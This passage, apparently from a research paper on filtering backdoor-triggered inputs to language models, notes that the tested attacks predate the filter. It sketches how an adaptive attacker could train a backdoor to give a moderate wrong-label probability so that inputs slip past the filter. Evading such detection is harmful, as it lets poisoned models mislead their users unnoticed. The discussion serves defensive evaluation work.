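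All three attacks are older than the filter, so the experiments don't show how it would perform against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker could train the backdoor to give the wrong label a probability of, say, 65% instead of nearly 100%. In a task with two labels, the model would still choose the wrong one, and if the second prompt left the probability at that level, the filter would let the input through.
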